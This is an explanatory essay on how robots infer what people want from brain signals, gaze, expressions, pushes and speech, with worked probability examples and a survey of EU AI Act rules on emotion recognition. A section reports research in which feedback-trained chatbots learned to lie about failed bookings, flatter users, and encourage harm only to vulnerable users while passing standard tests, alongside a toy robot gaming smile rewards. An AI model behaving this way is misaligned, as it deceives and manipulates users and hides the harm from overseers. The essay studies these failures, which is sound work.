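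Salazar-Gomez and colleagues proposed that the robot also react to a further error response, which would repair much of this damage. Suppose the robot switches back whenever it detects an error response to the switch, and the detector is equally accurate the second time. The robot restores 152 of the 190 correct choices it had undone, leaving 38 wrong. It also wrongly reverses 8 of the 40 corrections it had made. With the 10 mistakes the detector missed the first time, that makes 56 errors in 1,000, slightly more than the 50 the robot would have made by ignoring the person's brain signals.

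This problem is easy to miss in experiments where the robot errs often. In 2018, Joseph DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had seven untrained people supervise a robot that chose the right one of three drilling targets 70% of the time. With a robot that erred this often, 63% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be right. An error response only made the robot stop. The person then selected the right target with hand gestures, which the computer recognised from muscle signals in the forearm, and the success rate rose above 97%. A false alarm delayed the task but did not send the drill to the wrong place.

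A designer can also raise the threshold. If the scores for errors and for correct actions follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that flags only 1% of correct actions will catch about 26% of errors. In 1,000 actions, that gives 13 true alarms and 9 or 10 false ones. An alarm is then more likely right than wrong, but the detector misses about three quarters of the errors. It may be better to keep the sensitive threshold and have the robot respond to an alarm in a minor way, such as slowing down. At that threshold, the absence of an alarm also lowers the probability of an error from 5% to 1.3%.

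### Learning from many responses

False alarms do less harm when the robot learns from repeated alarms instead of acting on each one immediately. Over ten repetitions of an action, the detector in the example will go off about twice if the action is right and about eight times if it is wrong. If the false alarms are independent, a correct action has less than a 1% chance of setting off six or more alarms in ten repetitions.

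Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues demonstrated this kind of learning in 2015. Twelve people watched a device move step by step and judged whether each step brought it closer to a target. The device was a cursor in one experiment, a simulated robot arm in another and a real robot arm in the third. A classifier that was right about three-quarters of the time turned each brain response into a reward, and the device learned to reach the target without being given its position. The volunteers needed only a little training, and the method worked for several targets.

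A weak signal can be enough if the robot combines several responses. Suppose the person is equally likely to want the mug or the glass, and the robot's classifier is right 75% of the time. Each response then multiplies or divides the odds for the mug by 3. If the robot moves towards the mug four times and detects one error response, the odds for the mug are 3 × 3 × 3 / 3 = 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. But repetition corrects only random errors. If the gripper squeaks whenever it moves towards the mug, and the squeak surprises the person each time, the robot's estimate will keep shifting towards the glass.

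More recently, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used a graded signal to help a simulated arm learn to move objects past obstacles. The decoder supplied the probability of an error, so a doubtful brain response counted for less than a clear one. The arm also received a sparse reward for the task itself, so the brain signals helped it towards a goal that the researchers had already specified, whereas in Iturrate and colleagues' device the signals had to convey the goal.

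Also in 2025, Julia Santaniello and colleagues at Tufts University recorded 25 people as they observed or guided programs performing three tasks, one of which was picking up and placing objects with a robot. They used *functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, which shines light through the forehead to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain. This technique is less sensitive to muscle activity than EEG, but blood flow takes several seconds to respond, so the signal reflects a stretch of behaviour rather than a single action. Their classifiers estimated how well the program was performing, with an average F1 score of 0.67 for two levels of performance and 0.46 for three. Adding a small amount of data from the person whose signals were being classified improved the scores considerably. The study links brain signals to a program's performance but does not show that the program can learn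 from them.

### From brain activity to a mental state

Despite its name, an error-related potential doesn't necessarily show that a person has noticed an error. In 2006, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack criticised the practice of inferring a mental process from brain activity, which he called *reverse inference*. An experiment typically shows that a mental process activates some part of the brain, but other processes may activate that part too, so activity there doesn't necessarily reveal which process occurred.

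Poldrack illustrated the point with Broca's area, a region long associated with language. In a database of published brain scans, the area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8%). If a task is equally likely to involve language or not, activity there raises the probability that it does from 0.5 to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08), or about 0.7. Despite the area's reputation, its activity is weak evidence of language because, like the scowl, it has many other causes.

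Emotions have the same problem. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* states that the amygdala is involved in fear and the insula in disgust, but that activity in these regions is neither necessary nor sufficient for those feelings. EEG researchers have used an imbalance in activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain as a sign of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is), and Chanel and Mühl note that others interpret it as a tendency to approach or withdraw. These interpretations differ when an angry person reaches out to take the mug from the robot, because the person is approaching but is not pleased.

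One alternative to arguing from brain regions is to train a classifier on the whole pattern of brain activity and measure how often it is right about people who weren't in its training data. Poldrack, who helped develop this approach, reported with Yaroslav Halchenko and Stephen Hanson in 2009 that a classifier could identify which of eight tasks a new person was doing about 80% of the time, using data from 130 people. The inference then rests on a measured error rate, so researchers don't have to assume that a region has only one function. A robot with an EEG cap can treat the brain's response as it would a scowl, by measuring how often the response follows mistakes and how often it follows correct actions.

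Those rates hold only for situations like the ones in the test. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* points out that researchers looking for biomarkers of emotion usually choose films or scenarios that separate the emotions as clearly as possible, which makes classification easier than it would be in daily life. Poldrack's classifier was also limited to eight tasks, so it would have labeled a daydreaming person as doing one of them. An error detector can only report an error or no error, and surprising events can produce brain waves much like those that follow mistakes. If the doorbell rings as the robot correctly hands over the mug, the detector may well report an error, and a test in a quiet laboratory wouldn't show how often that happens.

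## Combining channels that disagree or repeat each other

The main reason to combine channels is that one often supplies context that another lacks. For example, an error detector that uses brain signals can't tell a person's response to a mistake from their response to a doorbell, but a robot that also has a microphone can detect the bell and discount the brain response. However, channels can also repeat each other, so that the robot counts the same evidence twice, or disagree, so that it has to decide how much weight to give each one.

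### Counting one glance twice

In the kitchen example, a glance at the mug raised the probability that the person wants it from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose the person then says "I could do with a coffee". People who want the mug say something like this with probability 0.8, and people who want the glass with probability 0.4, since some of them like iced coffee. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for the mug and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for the glass. These add up to 0.68, so the probability of the mug rises to 0.56 / 0.68, or about 0.82.

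Now suppose the robot runs one program that tracks the eyes and another that tracks the head. Both detect that the person looked at the mug, and the robot multiplies by 0.7 and 0.3 once for each program. The products are 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.392 and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036, and the probability of the mug is now about 0.92. The probability has risen without any new evidence, because the person turned to look at the mug only once.

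Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the signals are *conditionally independent*:

$$P(s_1, s_2 \mid \text{want}, \text{context}) = P(s_1 \mid \text{want}, \text{context}) \times P(s_2 \mid \text{want}, \text{context})$$

In other words, once we know what the person wants, observing one signal does not help predict the other. The glance and the remark about coffee tend to occur together, but they can meet this condition if that is only because the person wants the mug. Head and eye movements do not meet it, because people turn their heads towards what they are looking at, whatever they want. The robot should instead multiply by the probability of the head movement *given* the glance. If the head simply follows the eyes, this probability is the same for the mug and the glass, so it cancels out and the answer returns to 0.82.

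A second tracker can still help by catching the first one's errors. With a gaze tracker that is right 83% of the time, a recorded glance at the mug gave a probability of 0.63. If a head tracker is equally accurate, makes independent errors and also reports the mug, the correct probability is 0.68. More trackers cannot raise it above 0.7, because they can only establish that the person looked at the mug.

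Signals that arrive at different times can also share a cause. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* recommends using early signals such as gaze and muscle activity to form a prior, then confirming it with force measurements on contact. This uses the timing well, but the force comes from the same muscles, so if the robot mistakes bracing for the start of a lift, the force measurements may well confirm the mistake. The survey lists weighting the channels for different users and contexts as an open problem.

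### Treating every signal as a choice

To combine a command with a shove, the robot needs an observation model for each. Jeon and colleagues treat both as noisy choices, so the designer has to specify which options the person was choosing from in each case.

For a command, the options are all the instructions the person might have given, and each corresponds to the movements that would satisfy it. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. This is the reasoning used in the rational speech acts model, which Jeon and colleagues show is a special case of their own model.

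For a physical correction, the options are all the ways the person could have moved the arm at that moment. The robot works out the whole path each option would produce by bending its current path smoothly through the new position while keeping the start and end fixed. It then infers which reward functions would make the person prefer the path they chose.

This can reveal things that a command leaves out. Suppose the robot is again carrying tea over the laptop, and the person pushes the arm aside. For simplicity, assume they could only push or do nothing, and that $\beta$ is 2. If they care about the laptop, the path over it scores −1 and the detour 0, so they push with probability 0.88. If they don't care, the direct path scores 0 and the detour −0.5 because it takes longer, so they push with probability 0.27. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the push raises the probability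 that they care about the laptop to 0.77.

Facial expressions are harder to fit into this scheme. Jeon and colleagues don't cover them, and neither does *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which applies the scheme to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections. The closest case is reward and punishment, where the person chooses between +1 and −1. Jeon and colleagues take +1 as a preference for what the robot did, and −1 as a preference for what the person had expected it to do. A designer could treat a grimace as −1, but the only other option would be not grimacing, so every moment without a grimace would count as approval. People also don't usually choose their expressions to steer a robot. It is probably better to use measured rates for grimaces, as for scowls.

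With conditional independence, the probability of several pieces of feedback is the product of their separate probabilities:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i)))}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c)))}$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of options for the $i$-th piece of feedback, $c_i$ is the option the person chose, and $\psi_i$ converts an option into robot behaviour. Each kind of feedback has its own $\beta_i$, so the robot can give more weight to a deliberate command than to a clumsy shove.

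Jeon and colleagues point out that the assumption fails when people can choose which kind of feedback to give. Someone who switches the robot off when they could have pushed it aside has also shown that no nearby path was acceptable. In a simulation with patches of lava, a robot that took the unused option into account could rule out more reward functions than one that ignored it. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, the robot did badly because it assumed the choice was deliberate. A real person might shout "stop" instead of pushing the arm just because their hands are full.

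### Making pizza with a robot

In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined what people do in a shared task with what they tell the robot about its work. A robot arm passes ingredients to a person, who assembles a pizza. Both know which toppings the pizza needs, but only the person knows how they prefer to work. Eight weights describe these preferences. Six concern the order of ingredients, such as cheese before sauce, and two how many ingredients may be on the shared work surface at once.

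The method, called PIE, assumes that the same weights govern what the person does and what they want the robot to do. Each of the person's own actions therefore counts as implicit feedback. The robot treats that action as accepted and everything else the person could have done as rejected. Explicit feedback comes from two buttons. Pressing one accepts the robot's action and rejects its alternatives, while pressing the other does the reverse. The robot then looks for the weights $w$ that make all the feedback most probable:

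$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \prod_{k} \frac{\sum_{a \in f_k^+} \exp(\beta_k R_k(a))}{\sum_{a \in f_k^+ \cup f_k^-} \exp(\beta_k R_k(a))}$$

For the $k$-th piece of feedback, $f_k^+$ contains the accepted actions and $f_k^-$ the rejected ones. The score $R_k(a)$ of action $a$ combines progress on the pizza with the person's preferences. $\beta$ has one value for the person's actions and another for the buttons.

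Under this formula, approval is more informative than disapproval. If the robot has four possible actions and the current weights score them equally, approval of one has probability 1/4 and disapproval has probability 3/4. Weights that make the action clearly the best can raise the probability of approval fourfold, while weights that make it clearly the worst can raise the probability of disapproval by only a third. This is reasonable if people approve only of the best action, but the robot will infer too much from someone who presses the button to mean "good enough".

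Candon and colleagues first ran 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, in which the simulated person pressed the correct button after every step. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the estimated and true weights. Averaged over three settings of $\beta$, the final error was 0.25 with buttons alone, 0.24 with the person's actions alone and 0.15 with both. The improvement is clear, but the simulated person chose actions by the same formula the robot used to interpret them.

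The setting of $\beta$ mattered as much as the number of channels. At $\beta = 1$, the error with both channels was 0.08. The worst result, 0.44, came from using the buttons alone with $\beta$ at 0.1, because the robot treated perfectly reliable presses as nearly random. In a second experiment, assuming the wrong $\beta$ for the person's actions usually increased the error, especially when the person was less consistent than the robot assumed.

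If the robot sets $\beta$ too high, one mistake can outweigh a lot of good evidence. Suppose the person favours either cheese first or sauce first by one point, the robot is trying to infer which, and the person puts the cheese on first by accident. At $\beta = 1$, this multiplies the odds for cheese first by about 2.7. At $\beta = 10$, it multiplies them by about 22,000, and undoing that one slip would take many button presses at $\beta = 1$. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating human rationality can have "dire effects" on reward learning. It recommends fitting $\beta$ to real data for each kind of feedback, and finds that this helps even when people's errors are systematic.

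Candon and colleagues did this with 21 real people, using a practice pizza to set both values of $\beta$ for each person. Participants chose a preference from a list and made three more pizzas, and the researchers ran the learning afterwards on the recordings. They also computed how often a robot using the learned weights would depart from the best action:

| Feedback used | Error in the weights | Robot actions that conflict with the preference |
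|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 47% |
| The person's actions only | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

The differences in the first column were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and in the second column the combination did slightly worse than the person's actions alone. The errors are also several times larger than in the simulations, although there the robot had ten pizzas to learn from. At most, these results suggest that watching what people do was at least as useful as the buttons and required no extra effort from them. Both channels can also be wrong at the same time. A participant who forgot which preference they had chosen would assemble the pizza and press the buttons by the same wrong rule, and the agreement would make the robot more confident.

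### How wrong the model can be

No robot will ever have an exact model of a person, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of recorded actions drawn from a continuous range, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the robot assumes, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, but whose true reward is far from what the robot infers. This person differs from the model at precisely the recorded actions. If the robot recorded somebody pushing its arm aside by 20.37 cm, for instance, the hypothetical person would have a special preference for that exact distance. Real people are unlikely to differ from the model in such a targeted way.

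Their second result is more encouraging. It requires that, as the reward parameters change steadily in one direction, an action that has started to become less likely never becomes more likely again. (The exact condition, strong log-concavity, is somewhat stricter.) Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

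The left side is the average squared error in the reward parameters. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real action probabilities $\pi^*$ are from the assumed ones $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations $s$ the person gets into. Halving this discrepancy halves the limit on the squared error. The constant $c$ is small when actions hardly depend on the reward, so the guarantee is weak for channels such as scowls. Smiles may not satisfy the condition at all, because people also smile at a robot's mistakes. The probability of a smile may therefore fall and then rise again as the robot performs better.

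Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people steering a simulated moon lander, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these pilots, then had a learner infer the position of the landing pad from how the program flew. The learner's estimate improved steadily as they changed its model of the pilot from near-perfect flying towards the real style. This task was fairly easy because the learner had only one number to infer.

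A robot may need only a rough idea of how people go wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference "tremendously" when the simulated people had some other bias. But in many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong amount did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The robot would benefit from knowing that distance matters to the person who takes whichever vessel is nearer, even if it had to guess how much.

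### A push one way and a word the other

Channels can appear to conflict because they carry information about different things. Koley, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-Blimp*, describe a small helium blimp that people direct by pushing it and talking to it. The blimp has to infer both which goal the person has in mind and how they want it to travel there. Each guess takes the form

$$\dot{x} = A(x - x^*)$$

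where $x$ is the blimp's position, $\dot{x}$ its velocity and $x^*$ the goal. The matrix $A$ sets the shape of the route, which may be straight or curved. The program keeps many such guesses at once and, after each push or command, copies those that fit it well and discards those that fit badly. It always keeps a few guesses for every goal, so that one misleading signal can't eliminate the right one.

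After a push, the program compares the direction the blimp moves in with the direction each guess predicts. Cameras record this movement many times a second for five seconds, and the samples largely repeat one another. The program therefore gives each push a fixed total weight and divides it among the samples, so a faster camera would not make the program more confident. Spoken commands ("straight", "left", "right" and "back") count as evidence for goals in that direction from the blimp. They affect only the choice of goal, while a push is also evidence about the route. Koley and colleagues also built in pointing gestures but didn't evaluate them. The program treats a gesture like a spoken direction, so if somebody said "go right" while pointing right, it would apparently count the same instruction twice.

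Five people each did 60 trials in which they guided a blimp to one of eight possible goals, using only pushes in 20 trials, only voice in 20 and both in 20. A trial succeeded if the blimp reached the right goal within five interactions. People succeeded in 86 of 100 trials with both channels and in 63 of 100 with voice alone. Most successes with both channels took two interactions. Pushing alone often worked at the first attempt, but when it didn't, people had to walk over to the blimp to correct it. All five said they had settled on pushing the blimp roughly the right way and then using a spoken command to choose between the remaining goals.

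In another test, an obstacle blocked the straight path to Goal 2, and the blimp had no information about it. The person pushed the blimp towards Goal 1 and then said "go right". The program combined the push and the command, and sent the blimp to Goal 2 along a curve that avoided the obstacle. It would have sent the blimp to Goal 1 if it had acted on the push alone, but discarding the push would have lost the information about the route.

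The program gives new evidence a lot of weight relative to its prior. In simulations, Koley and colleagues started it with 40% of its guesses on the goal farthest from the right one, and it needed an average of 1.88 interactions to find the right goal, compared with 1.75 from a neutral start. They present this as robustness, which it is if the prior is wrong. But a single misrecognized command can override a correct prior just as easily.

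### "I'm fine", with a grimace

The push and the command were both deliberate, and the person meant them to work together. Combining a deliberate signal with one the person may not have meant to give is harder. Suppose the robot hands someone a glass, and they say "I'm fine" with a grimace. The robot can trust the words and leave the glass, trust the face and fetch the mug, or ask which they want.

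Suppose that one person in ten would have preferred the mug. These people grimace 25% of the time and the others 5%, as in the earlier example of scowls. The grimace alone raises the probability that this person wants the mug from 10% to 36%. Suppose also that people say "I'm fine" 90% of the time when they are happy with the glass and, out of politeness, 40% of the time when they aren't. If the words and the grimace are conditionally independent, the words bring the probability down to 20%.

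The grimace and the words may not be independent, because people often say "I'm fine" to reassure anyone who saw them grimace. If people who grimace say it equally often whether or not they want the mug, the words add no evidence, and the probability stays at 36%.

This difference can change what the robot should do. Suppose that leaving the wrong vessel or swapping the right one costs 4 units of annoyance, and that a question costs 1 and gets an honest answer. The expected costs are:

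| | Mug wanted with probability 20% | Mug wanted with probability 36% |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the words and leave the glass | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Trust the face and fetch the mug | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Ask | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the signals are independent, the robot should leave the glass. If the words were a response to the grimace, it should ask. Trusting the face is the worst choice in both cases, because even after a grimace most people are happy with the glass.

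Asking is less useful if people won't answer honestly. If only half of those who want the mug would admit it, the loss from asking in the second column rises to 1.7, and the robot would do better to leave the glass. "Would you rather have the mug?" is a better question than "Are you sure?" because it lets them change the drink without complaining.

The stakes can also reverse the order. If the grimace might mean that the gripper is pinching the person's finger, the robot should let go at once and ask afterwards, even if the chance is only 1%, because letting go does almost no harm and waiting for an answer could hurt the person. A robot can therefore reasonably stop what it is doing because of a facial expression alone, but it needs more evidence to decide what to do instead.

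Repeated conflicts can show that the robot's model is wrong. If two independent channels are each right 90% of the time, and one points to the mug and the other to the glass, the combined probability is 0.5, the same as with no evidence. But they should disagree only 18% of the time. If they disagree in 40% of cases, they may be less reliable than the model assumes, or the person may want something the model doesn't include. For example, "I'm fine" can also mean "no, thank you" when a robot holds out a glass. The grimace would then agree with the words, and the person would want neither the mug nor the glass.

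## When the machine's use of a signal changes the signal

Someone who notices that the robot fetches a mug whenever they grimace can start grimacing on purpose, or can learn to keep a straight face so that it doesn't respond. The robot's observation model is then wrong, because its grimace rates came from people who weren't trying to influence the robot. A robot can also spoil a signal itself by learning to cause smiles in ways unrelated to helping. Some people will also object to the camera, whatever the robot does with the pictures.

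### Masking, exaggeration and teaching

Most expressions are partly deliberate to begin with. *Dances with Robots*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hone, summarises the psychologist Michael Argyle's account of why people show emotion. Disgust at spoiled food is a direct bodily reaction, and a look of fear may have evolved to warn others. But people send the most common displays on purpose, such as a smile on opening an unwanted present. These displays depend on who else is there. Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston found in 1979 that people were five to ten times more likely to smile at other people than at inanimate things.

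Practice can change even the "honest signals" that are supposed to be hard to fake. Hone's group gave participants automated feedback on such signals, and the participants improved their self-presentation and their results in tasks such as negotiating. A robot that visibly reacts to an expression gives its user much the same feedback, so people may learn to control the expression without trying to.

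The museum visitors who trained a video game character provide more direct evidence. Visitors exaggerated their expressions if they knew these would help, and became easier to read. But they had reason to help, and someone who expects a machine to judge them may instead hide what they feel.

The table shows how these changes affect what a machine can infer from a scowl, again assuming that 10% of people are annoyed. The first row uses the earlier rates, and the rates in the other rows are invented.

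| What the person is doing | Scowls if annoyed | Scowls if not | Probability of annoyance after a scowl | Probability without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the robot | 25% | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Hiding annoyance | 10% | 5% | 18% | 10% |
| Scowling to hurry it up | 90% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| Teaching it | 90% | 1% | 91% | 1% |

Once people are taught to scowl when a robot annoys them, a scowl is strong evidence of annoyance and its absence is strong evidence against it. But they now have to watch the robot and remember to react. The scowl has become explicit feedback, and someone making that effort could usually say "not the glass" instead, which also tells the robot what was wrong. Deliberate expressions are most useful to people who can't easily speak or use their hands.

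A robot that has adapted to a teacher will also misread that person once they get tired of teaching. When they don't scowl, it will put the probability of annoyance at 1%, although the correct figure has returned to 8%. If two people share a robot that tries to please whoever seems more annoyed, each has a reason to scowl harder than the other, and scowls soon become a weak sign of annoyance.

### A robot rewarded for smiles

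Smiles look like a convenient reward because a camera can count them all day without anyone pressing a button. Suppose a designer records a robot that brings people a mug half the time and a glass half the time, and finds that they smile 30% of the time when it brings the one they wanted and 15% of the time when it brings the other. The correlation is real, and we can assume the smile detector makes no mistakes.

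The designer then has the robot vary its behaviour and repeat whatever gets the most smiles. Eventually it tries wobbling the mug as if about to drop it. This sometimes spills the tea, but people find it funny:

| What the robot does | Person gets the drink they wanted | Person smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Brings the glass | 20% | 18% |
| Brings the mug | 80% | 27% |
| Wobbles the mug | 40% | 60% |

As long as the robot only chose between the mug and the glass, more smiles meant more people with the right drink. The wobble breaks that link, which is why a learner that searches for smiles will settle on it. In the designer's recordings, two-thirds of smiles came from people who had the right drink. Once the robot wobbles the mug every time, that share falls to 40%, if people smile equally often whether or not it spills. A more accurate smile detector would only help the robot find the wobble sooner.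 The example is plausible, since people smiled about twice as often at the dancing robot when it got a step wrong.

### Chatbots trained on a thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this kind of failure in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to make well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then sent it back to the users. They used about 128,000 different opening situations in four settings:

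- In the booking setting, the tool for making bookings failed, but users couldn't see this and gave bad ratings when they heard about an error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. Those who did it had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
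- In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.
- In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the method found new responses only by random sampling. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

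In further tests of the therapy setting, most users gave sensible ratings and a few rewarded harmful encouragement. When these few were 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. The reward favours this behaviour, because if each of 100 users can give one point, a chatbot that treats everyone responsibly gets 98 points, and one that harmfully encourages just the two vulnerable users gets 100. Someone who checked 50 random conversations would expect to find one bad one. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which don't contain the cues that set off the behaviour, showed no difference from the original model.

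The users were simulated, and the researchers built them to reward harmful answers. They call the advice setting unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that training will find such weaknesses when they exist, but not how many people have them. A household robot would probably be better placed to exploit them than these chatbots were. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit because the model usually has no information about them as individuals, whereas a robot sees the same person every day.

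### Engagement

Time spent with a machine is another tempting reward. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines it with a mathematical model of a media platform that aims to make its users better off but observes only how much they use it. The users have inconsistent preferences, so what they do in the moment can differ from what they want. In the model, users can have long sessions that they get very little out of. Changes to the platform can also raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit altogether.

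A much simpler model shows how both can happen. Suppose a robot chats to people after bringing their tea. The first remark is worth 5 units to the listener, and each further one costs them 1, because they have other things to do. After each remark they stay for another out of habit with probability $p$, and otherwise leave. The average number of remarks is then $1/(1-p)$, and the average value of the chat is

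$$5 - \left(\frac{1}{1-p} - 1\right)$$

At $p = 0.5$, people hear two remarks and gain 4 units. If the robot learns to end each remark on a cliffhanger and $p$ rises to 0.8, they hear five and gain 1 unit. At $p = 0.9$, they hear ten and lose 4 units, and anyone who expects this will stop asking the robot for tea. Until then, a robot that measured its success by counting remarks would have recorded only improvement.

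The count is ambiguous even before people leave. If $p$ rises to 0.8 because the later remarks have become interesting, and each now adds 1 unit instead of subtracting 1, people again hear five remarks but gain 9 units. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly conclude that more engagement on a platform can be good or bad for users, depending on which features of the content changed to produce it.

### Countermeasures

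Williams and colleagues tried filtering the training data by having a second language model remove conversations it judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer people away from making them, which is harder to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that were left. The researchers also mixed in standard safety examples. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was solved.

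The designer could restrict the kitchen robot to behaviours for which somebody has checked that smiles go with satisfaction. That rules out the wobble, but also useful behaviours the robot might have discovered, such as asking first. Letting it move away from tested behaviour in small steps is still risky, because many small steps can take it far from anything that was tested.

The robot could also treat a smile as evidence about what the person wants rather than as a reward. Its observation model would then include its own action. Most people would find a wobbling mug funny whatever they wanted, so a smile at one would hardly change the robot's estimate.

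Treating smiles as evidence is probably the soundest of these remedies, but it works only for actions whose effect on smiles somebody has measured.

Finally, the designer could check the robot against a measure it isn't trained on, such as by asking people in the evening whether the tea was all right. By then, people who laughed at the wobble may remember the wet sleeve. The evening answers have to stay out of the reward, or the robot may learn to ask when people are in a good mood. Even then, a designer who keeps retraining the robot until the answers improve is slowly optimising for them too.

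### Objecting to being read

People may object to a robot reading their face or pulse even if it uses the result only to fetch the right drink. They can't withhold these signals from it the way they can choose not to speak. Hone gives the example of the pupils, whose changes a camera can easily measure but people don't notice in themselves.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates some of this. It defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the definition in EU data protection law, this one doesn't require that the data could identify the person.

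The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) name voice, gait, keystrokes, eye tracking, heartbeats and EEG as sources of biometric data. Applied to the channels a robot might use, the definition and the draft give roughly this division:

| Channel | Inside the definition | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Inferring emotion from the rhythm of typing | Inferring emotion from what the text says |
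| Speech | Inferring anger from pitch and loudness | Probably the transcribed words alone, by analogy with typed text |
| Face | Inferring satisfaction from a smile | Counting smiles |
| Gaze | Inferring interest or a goal from eye tracking | Detecting that a driver is falling asleep |
| Gesture and posture | Inferring that someone is about to fight | Detecting a raised hand and inferring nothing from it |
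| Heart and brain | Inferring mood from heart rate or EEG | Detecting pain or fatigue |

Skin conductance and muscle activity presumably count too, because they are physiological. Ratings and button presses don't, unless the system analyses how the person presses the button.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban mentions only emotions, but according to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines extend it to intentions. A call centre may not use webcams to track its employees' anger, but CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists tracking customers' emotions by voice among the uses the ban does not cover.

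Read literally, this could ban much of ordinary robotics. An assembly-line robot that uses eye tracking to predict which part a worker will reach for is inferring an intention from biometric data in a workplace. The safety exception probably covers this if the purpose is to keep the robot's arm out of the way, but probably not if it is to hand over the part sooner. The draft's examples concern inferences such as anger, customer satisfaction and the likelihood of a fight, so regulators may never apply the rule to a worker reaching for a part, but the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts.

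Outside workplaces and schools, the EU AI Act allows emotion recognition but generally classes it as high-risk, with duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act exempts some low-risk uses, but not systems that profile people, and the draft guidelines count predicting someone's personal preferences as profiling. So a robot that learns its user's tastes from their face would have trouble claiming the exemption.

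The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that the duty to tell people has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. It falls on the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system professionally. Someone who uses a robot privately at home isn't a deployer under the Act, so there may be nobody obliged to tell a dinner guest that the robot is reading their face.

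Hone argues that the law puts too much weight on whether a system labels a signal as an emotion, and too little on what the system does with the signal. A robot could adapt to people's signals, and influence them, without ever inferring an emotion. The definition also covers inferring intentions, which closes part of this gap, and the draft guidelines add that calling anger an "attitude" doesn't avoid the rules. But the robot that wobbles the mug only counts smiles and arguably infers nothing, so it might fall outside the definition, while a more careful robot that used the same smiles to estimate people's satisfaction would fall under it. The Act separately bans manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and spilled tea is not significant harm.

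Besides telling people how their personal data will be used, EU data protection law requires a legal basis for using it, such as consent, which counts only if the person is free to refuse. So a robot has to remain useful to someone who turns the camera off and asks for the mug out loud. It also shouldn't draw conclusions from the refusal. If people with an illness to hide turn the camera off 30% of the time and everyone else 10% of the time, then by Bayes' rule, turning it off triples the odds that the person is ill, and the refusal would reveal something about what they were trying to keep private.

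## Why signals of intent do not settle what a person values

Suppose that everyone lets the robot read them, nobody performs for it, and it never misreads a glance, a scowl or a pulse. It could then tell what people were about to do and how they felt about what it had just done. It still wouldn't know what they value. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nonverbal and bodily signals respond to what is happening now or what the person expects to happen soon.
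2. Values also concern absent people, distant outcomes and choices the person has never faced.
3. The same signals fit several combinations of values, beliefs and errors.
4. So these signals alone do not determine what a person values.

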